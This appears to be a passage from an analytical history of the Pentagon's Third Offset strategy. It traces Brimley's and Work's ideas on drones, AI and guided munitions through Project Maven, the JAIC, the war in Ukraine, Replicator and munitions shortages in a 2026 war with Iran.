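The published amounts add up to only about $12 billion, and many of the programmes were secret. The plan also left out basic research in military laboratories, where some AI work took place. But the category closest to Work's vision received about a sixth of the $18 billion, less than either conventional strike weapons or undersea warfare.

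Critics found Work's version harder to connect to a particular war. *Is the U.S. Military's Plan to Keep its Edge Fatally Flawed?*, published in War on the Rocks, argued that the offset Work described had little connection to the difficulty of operating near Eurasia and lacked an economic explanation of why it would succeed. Eisenhower's nuclear weapons had been expensive, but they cost less than the large army they replaced. Brimley's argument also had an economic basis, since it relied on cheap drones overwhelming expensive defences, but it still needed evidence that the drones would be cheap enough.

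### Whether the advantage would last

Work said the United States had known in the 1970s that the Soviet Union could not match its information technology, but he could not say the same about China and AI, because companies around the world were developing and selling the technology. Brimley expected rivals to match any new advantage within a decade. He and Scharre also wrote that small countries, or even armed groups, might field large robotic forces, since military power would depend less on population and wealth.

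James Hasik, a professor at the National Defense University, questioned the choice of AI itself. In *Beyond the Third Offset* (2018), he wrote that it was "not obvious" how AI and autonomy would offset an opponent's strengths, and he doubted that they would give the United States an enduring advantage. The objection is serious because an offset is meant to avoid competing with an opponent on equal terms. If both sides can buy similar software and drones, the result may be parity again.

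Work accepted that others would copy American advances, so he argued that the United States should be a "fast leader" and stay ahead of the "fast followers". He also thought American troops were better at solving problems on their own, while authoritarian governments would distrust their soldiers and automate as much as possible. He called this a hypothesis and would not promise the advantage in people would last. His main evidence for the hypothesis was that the Soviet Union had planned a fully automated system for finding and striking targets.

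In *20YY*, Brimley and Work also suggested that the United States could gain an advantage by developing unmanned systems with Japan and South Korea, which were leaders in robotics. But staying ahead depends on adopting technology quickly, and *20YY* warned that other countries could outpace the "slow-moving U.S. defense bureaucracy". Hasik's doubts are therefore less about the value of AI in war than about whether it would favour the United States for long.

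### Who decides to kill

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm to civilians, and these decisions often depend on context. Work and Brimley expected people to remain better than machines at understanding context for some time, which is a reason not to let a drone choose human targets on its own. There is also a moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill a person, and it may be unclear who is responsible if the machine makes a mistake.

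*20YY* proposed that a swarm should move, jam radars and find targets by itself, but that a person should authorise lethal attacks. This fitted Pentagon policy at the time, which restricted autonomous lethal force to a few defensive roles under human supervision. Other countries had gone further. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, could find and attack radars without human oversight.

Work also said that people should decide when to use lethal force, but he allowed for automatic defence. Israel's Iron Dome, for instance, calculates where incoming rockets will land and does not intercept those heading for empty ground. A machine that shoots down a rocket raises fewer legal problems than one that attacks a vehicle that may have civilians inside.

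Opponents will try to jam drones' communications, and an attacking drone that loses contact with its operator must either stop attacking or continue without approval. *20YY* relied on better-protected communications to reduce this problem. By 2018 Brimley and his co-authors were less certain. They wrote that if the United States wanted the full benefit of swarms, officials would have to decide whether drones could attack without timely human approval. They called the human role perhaps the most important question of doctrine, but did not answer it.

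They did offer one way to keep people in control. A hypersonic missile could reach a distant target before the target moved, so a person could approve the strike and the missile would not need to search for the target on its own. But faster missiles give the other side less time to react.

### The danger of striking first

Brimley had warned that parity could encourage both sides to strike first, and unmanned systems could add to the danger. *20YY* cited a Chinese military drone that flew towards the disputed Senkaku Islands in September 2013. Japan sent F-15 fighters, and the two governments exchanged threats. Over decades, the crews of ships and aircraft had developed habits that helped them avoid clashes, but there were no comparable rules for drones. Brimley and Scharre added that governments might use force more readily when their own people were not at risk, and that autonomous weapons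 "could spark an accidental war".

Drones might also make some crises safer, because a government can lose one without losing a pilot and so may feel less pressure to retaliate. This argument is stronger for a single surveillance drone than for a large armed swarm that could disable an opponent's defences within minutes.

Some of Brimley's proposals would increase the danger. If the United States placed hundreds of armed submersibles near Chinese ports before a war, it could attack with little warning. China would then have a reason to destroy the submersibles early, or to use its ships before it lost them. Brimley described the idea as useful for deterrence but did not discuss how China might respond. *Building the Future Force* predicted that opponents would launch pre-emptive strikes, yet its main recommendation was to shorten the time between finding a target and destroying it. That would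 help American forces in a war, but it could also make an opponent more afraid of waiting to strike.

*20YY* called for new norms of behaviour to manage these encounters, but did not say what the norms should be or how rivals would verify compliance. Verification would be hard because a system's level of autonomy depends on software that inspectors cannot see from outside.

### The Navy's tanker drone

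The armed services also influenced which unmanned systems the Pentagon would buy. Work and Brimley had predicted "cultural or institutional antibodies" to drones that threatened the work of existing crews, and they suggested watching the debate over drones on aircraft carriers. The Navy's 2013 tests of the experimental X-47B had already shown that a drone could operate from a carrier. The Navy was also adding drones to its P-8 patrol squadrons, where they supported the planes' crews.

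By December 2016 the planned carrier drone was the Stingray, a tanker that would refuel other aircraft in flight. Brimley told the Senate it was still unclear whether the Stingray could later develop into a stealthy strike aircraft. He supported it anyway because refuelling would let the carrier's aircraft reach targets from farther away.

Brimley wrote that the Navy had been required to develop the tanker, so resistance from naval aviators cannot fully explain the choice. Still, the tanker fitted the Navy's existing way of fighting much better than a strike drone would have. It dealt with the carrier's lack of range but did little about numbers, since crewed aircraft would still make the attacks.

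## After 2017: Project Maven, the JAIC and later programmes

The Pentagon stopped using the name "Third Offset" soon after Donald Trump became president in January 2017, but it kept much of the policy. James Mattis, the new secretary of defense, kept Work as his deputy until July. The new administration retained few of Obama's officials, so Hasik inferred that Mattis liked the Third Offset.

On 19 January 2018, ten days after Brimley's death, Mattis published a summary of a new National Defense Strategy. It put long-term competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism and promised broad investment in autonomy and AI. Work had made the same two countries his priority in 2014, before the White House agreed, and his position was now official policy, although the summary did not use his term "Third Offset".

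Greg Grant, Work's former aide, told Manea that "a direct line" connects the Third Offset to the 2018 strategy, and that much of the document came from conversations between Work and Mattis. Grant helped run the Third Offset, so he is not a neutral judge of its influence. Russia's seizure of Crimea and China's military build-up would also have pushed any administration in this direction.

Some of Brimley's colleagues worked on the policy at the Pentagon. Elbridge Colby, who led the development of the 2018 strategy, had come from CNAS. Ben FitzGerald, Brimley's co-author on "Game Changers", joined the Pentagon's acquisition office. Both men knew Brimley's arguments and were in a position to use them, but this does not show that they took the strategy from him.

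Other parts of the Third Offset also outlived the name. The Silicon Valley office, DIUx, became permanent and dropped "Experimental" from its title. Grant believes the Third Offset started the Army and the Marine Corps thinking about how to sink ships from land. Work's office had slipped a line about the Army's coastal artillery in the 1800s into one of Hagel's speeches. According to Grant, the line gave cover to officers who already wanted anti-ship missiles.

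### Project Maven

On 26 April 2017 Work signed a memorandum creating the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The team's first task was to build software that could recognise objects in this video, in support of the campaign against the Islamic State.

The software used machine learning. People labelled vehicles, buildings and other objects in many thousands of images, and the software learned from these examples to find similar objects in new footage. It marked possible matches on an analyst's screen, and the analyst decided whether they mattered. The software did not choose targets or fire weapons, although what an analyst found could lead to a strike. Units in the field began using the software that December.

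Work wanted a project whose results troops could see. Grant told Manea that most of the Pentagon's AI work at the time was "hobby projects" and that officials struggled to picture what AI would do for them. Grant directed a panel that looked for promising ideas inside the department and took them to Work, and he said Maven was probably the best example of one that succeeded.

Google supplied some of the technology for Project Maven. In the spring of 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. The protesters feared that the military could use the same technology to select people to kill. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out work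 on weapons. It removed that commitment in February 2025.

Work and Brimley had counted on commercial companies to develop much of the technology for robotic warfare. The protest exposed a risk in that plan, since the companies' engineers could refuse to take part. Other contractors continued Maven after Google withdrew. One of them, the data-analysis company Palantir, built the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and sensor data from many sources and helps commanders choose targets faster.

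The system has since spread well beyond drone video. A five-year contract extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). According to Pentagon officials, about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That March, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, ordered the department to make it a formal, permanent programme by the end of the financial year.

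Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. That figure is evidence of speed, but it does not show how many of the targets were correctly identified, or how many the military would have struck without Maven. Stanley also said the Pentagon did not know whether its supply chains could support that rate for months or years.

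Maven was still growing at the end of 2026. It had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Wider licensing took effect on 1 October, and *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Marines were extending access across their service. In November, Poland signed a contract for the system, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026).

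There is little evidence that Brimley influenced Maven, and any influence would have come through Work. Work's memorandum refers to "numerous studies" on the need for AI but names none of them. *20YY* said little about AI. *Building the Future Force* was much closer to Maven in content, but it was still unfinished when the project began.

### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

Maven was a single team working on one problem. On 27 June 2018 Patrick Shanahan, Work's successor as deputy secretary, ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to spread AI across the department. The JAIC would give the armed services shared data, tools and standards, and run some large projects itself. Its first director was Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had overseen Maven and was not related to the deputy secretary.

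The JAIC began with fairly safe uses of AI. One project predicted when helicopter parts would fail, and another mapped wildfires and floods from aerial images. Its budget grew from about $90 million in 2019 to more than $200 million a year.

But the services kept control of most of their money and data, and the JAIC could not make them cooperate. A RAND study for Congress, *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf and colleagues, 2019), found that the centre lacked the authority to do its job. Congress then had the centre report directly to the deputy secretary and gave it limited power to sign its own contracts. The JAIC's leaders also shifted from building software to helping other offices use it.

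In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered the JAIC to merge with the Pentagon's offices for data and digital services to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which was fully running by June 2022. The new office does similar work to the JAIC but has more control over the data that AI systems need.

Computing power has since become another obstacle. James Mazol, a senior research official, said at the conference Harper covered that the Pentagon could not train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. He wanted Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a programme of data centres that the government would own and contractors would run.

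The JAIC's connection to Brimley is weaker than Maven's. Its founding order does not mention him or *20YY*, and Work had left a year earlier. Work influenced it mainly through Maven and Jack Shanahan. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers chaired by Google's former head Eric Schmidt, had separately recommended a central organisation for AI. The JAIC's early work on maintenance and disaster response had little to do with Brimley's main concern, parity in guided munitions.

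### Drones in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 started a long war between two armies with guided weapons, which tested Brimley's forecasts better than anything in the Pentagon did. Grant, who has spent two years visiting Ukrainian front-line units, described to Manea command posts where some 60 screens show a brigade's whole sector day and night, and a front line where anything that moves can be hit within minutes. This fits Brimley's prediction that finding the enemy would become easier than hiding.

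Brimley had also expected small guided missiles to make hills and buildings poor shelter. In Ukraine, cheap drones did most of this, each steered by a pilot watching a live video feed. Grant says the far side of a hill no longer protects troops from these drones.

The war in Ukraine has only partly supported Brimley's claim that parity would restore the importance of mass. Ukraine needs enormous numbers of drones, but soldiers and vehicles that gather in one place now attract so many attacks that, in Grant's words, "concentration equals destruction".

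The ground war also fits Preble's forecast of defensive dominance better than Brimley's view that guided weapons favour the attacker. Neither side can easily gather enough armour for a breakthrough, and Ukrainian soldiers told Grant that using tanks there was senseless. The defender may not have the same advantage in a Pacific war, where an attacker could hit fixed air bases in the first hours.

Ukraine has lost thousands of drones to jamming. *20YY* had proposed better-protected communications as the remedy, but Ukraine's engineers have increasingly chosen autonomy instead. The pilot finds a target on the video feed and taps it, and onboard software guides the drone for the rest of the attack. A person still chooses the target, as Work and Brimley wanted, but may be unable to stop the attack if the radio link fails.

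Adapting quickly has mattered as much as the drones themselves. Units use footage from the day's fighting to retrain their software at night, and engineers often counter a new kind of jamming within 48 hours. Russia has built specialist drone units of its own. Neither country needed a lead in advanced technology to do this, which supports Hasik's doubt that autonomy would give the United States a lasting advantage.

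### Replicator and the Drone Dominance Program

In August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She said it would help overcome China's biggest advantage, which was mass. This was the closest the Pentagon had come to the central proposal of *20YY*. Hicks had worked with Brimley and knew his interests. But by 2023 many analysts were making the same argument, and the war in Ukraine was a more obvious inspiration than a 2014 think-tank paper.

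Replicator missed its August 2025 target. Press reports put the number of systems delivered by then in the hundreds. The Pentagon moved the work to a new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Work and Brimley had warned that the United States could lose its lead in robotics because of a slow bureaucracy, and Replicator is good evidence for that warning. It is weaker evidence against cheap drones, since the Pentagon never fielded enough of them to find out what they could do.

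Pete Hegseth, who became secretary of defense in 2025, also favoured drones. He exempted them from his planned budget cuts, according to Foreign Affairs (2025). Under his Drone Dominance Program, the Defense Department plans to spend $1.1 billion on some 340,000 drones by the end of 2027, according to *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, August 2026).

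That is about $3,200 per drone, which suggests that small attack drones can be as cheap as the argument of *20YY* required. But such drones fly tens of kilometres at most, while a war over Taiwan could require weapons that travel a thousand or more. The Pentagon has also made agreements with companies to produce low-cost cruise missiles, which are a better test of whether it can afford long-range weapons in large numbers.

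### Munitions in the war with Iran

Brimley had argued in 2014 and 2016 for more munitions, but the Pentagon did not follow this advice consistently. Foreign Policy's *The Pentagon Isn't Buying Enough Ammo* (2024) noted that even the campaigns over Kosovo in 1999 and against the Islamic State from 2014 had nearly exhausted stocks of some guided weapons. The Pentagon's 2025 budget request for important types of munitions was nevertheless $1.2 billion lower than the previous year's.

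The war with Iran in 2026 used up these stocks quickly. American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, according to CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. Over the previous decade the Pentagon had bought an average of 86 a year, so the war consumed almost 12 years of purchases. An earlier CSIS analysis, covered by Fortune (2026), estimated the share of other weapons used in the first seven weeks:

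| Weapon | Share of stockpile used |
|---|---|
| Precision Strike Missile, for attacking ground targets | At least 45 percent |
| THAAD interceptor, for stopping ballistic missiles | At least 50 percent |
| Patriot interceptor, for stopping ballistic missiles | Almost 50 percent |

By October the United States had used more than half of its high-end interceptors, according to Carlton Haelig's CNAS study *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget*. Haelig judged the proposed 2027 budget "necessary but insufficient" despite a large increase in purchases. The Navy, for example, asked for 785 Tomahawks, but industry had recently been making fewer than 200 a year.

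The United States still had large stocks of artillery shells and ordinary bombs, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted in August. CSIS told the Associated Press, in a report carried by PBS, that there were enough munitions for any plausible course of the Iran war. The danger was that a war with China might start before the Pentagon could replace its advanced munitions. In November, as Trump considered whether to resume the Iran war, Park (2026) still found in *Munition Inventories* that a few types were critically short.

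Iran also used the method of attack that Work and Brimley had recommended in *20YY* as a way for the United States to impose costs on its opponents. It used cheap drones against so many places that the United States needed short-range defences at every important site. CNAS (2026) reported in March that the Army was using its Coyote interceptors, which shoot down drones, faster than manufacturers could supply them.

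Iran was far from parity with the United States, so the war does not establish how American forces would do against China. But it does show that better targeting cannot replace munitions. Maven helped commanders find targets quickly, and a force that finds targets faster needs more weapons sooner.

CFR's *Out of Ammo* (2026) reached a conclusion close to Brimley's. It called for large numbers of "precise mass" systems, meaning drones and other guided weapons cheap enough to lose, as the most viable way to deter China. It would still keep expensive missiles for the targets that need them. Co-author Michael Horowitz had worked on new military capabilities in the Pentagon under President Joe Biden.

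### Verdicts on the Third Offset

Grant defends the Third Offset mainly because it changed what the Pentagon focused on. He told Manea that in 2014 the department was absorbed in fighting insurgents and gave little thought to China. The Third Offset brought senior officials together around a single problem, and many of the officers involved later moved into important posts. He also sees its influence in the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters and can draw enemy fire away from them.

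Grant credits the Third Offset with less influence over weapons. Work thought hypersonic missiles were too expensive to buy in large numbers and wanted cheap autonomous systems instead, but the Pentagon was slower to accept this than to accept AI. Grant thinks the department is only now "starting to come around", because of the war in Ukraine. His account implies that the Third Offset changed officials' concerns before it changed procurement.

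Writing in 2018, Hasik thought the effort had concentrated on technology and neglected the changes in organisation and tactics needed to make it useful. Work had complained that it drove him "crazy" when people equated the Third Offset with AI and autonomy, but Hasik found that Work often encouraged this in his speeches. Hasik pointed to the Army's Future Combat Systems, a network of crewed and unmanned vehicles that the Pentagon cancelled in 2009 after years of technical trouble. He thought stealth aircraft and new uses for existing missiles might offset Chinese and Russian strengths more cheaply and with less risk.

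A more recent criticism came from Brimley's own think tank. In *Stuck in the Cul-de-Sac* (CNAS, 2025), Haelig and Philip Sheers examined more than a decade of efforts to modernise the armed forces to counter China, and concluded that the Pentagon had put innovation ahead of deterrence. Rising development costs had left less money for weapons already in production, and the armed forces had shrunk while China's grew. Donnelly had made much the same objection to Brimley in 2015.

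The criticism covers many programmes that Brimley had nothing to do with, and he had wanted more missiles as well as new technology. Haelig and Sheers also think the United States needs new technology to keep a long-term advantage, but they describe a "dangerous window of opportunity" for China in the meantime. A decade after Brimley called for a new offset, the United States had not regained the secure lead he wanted.
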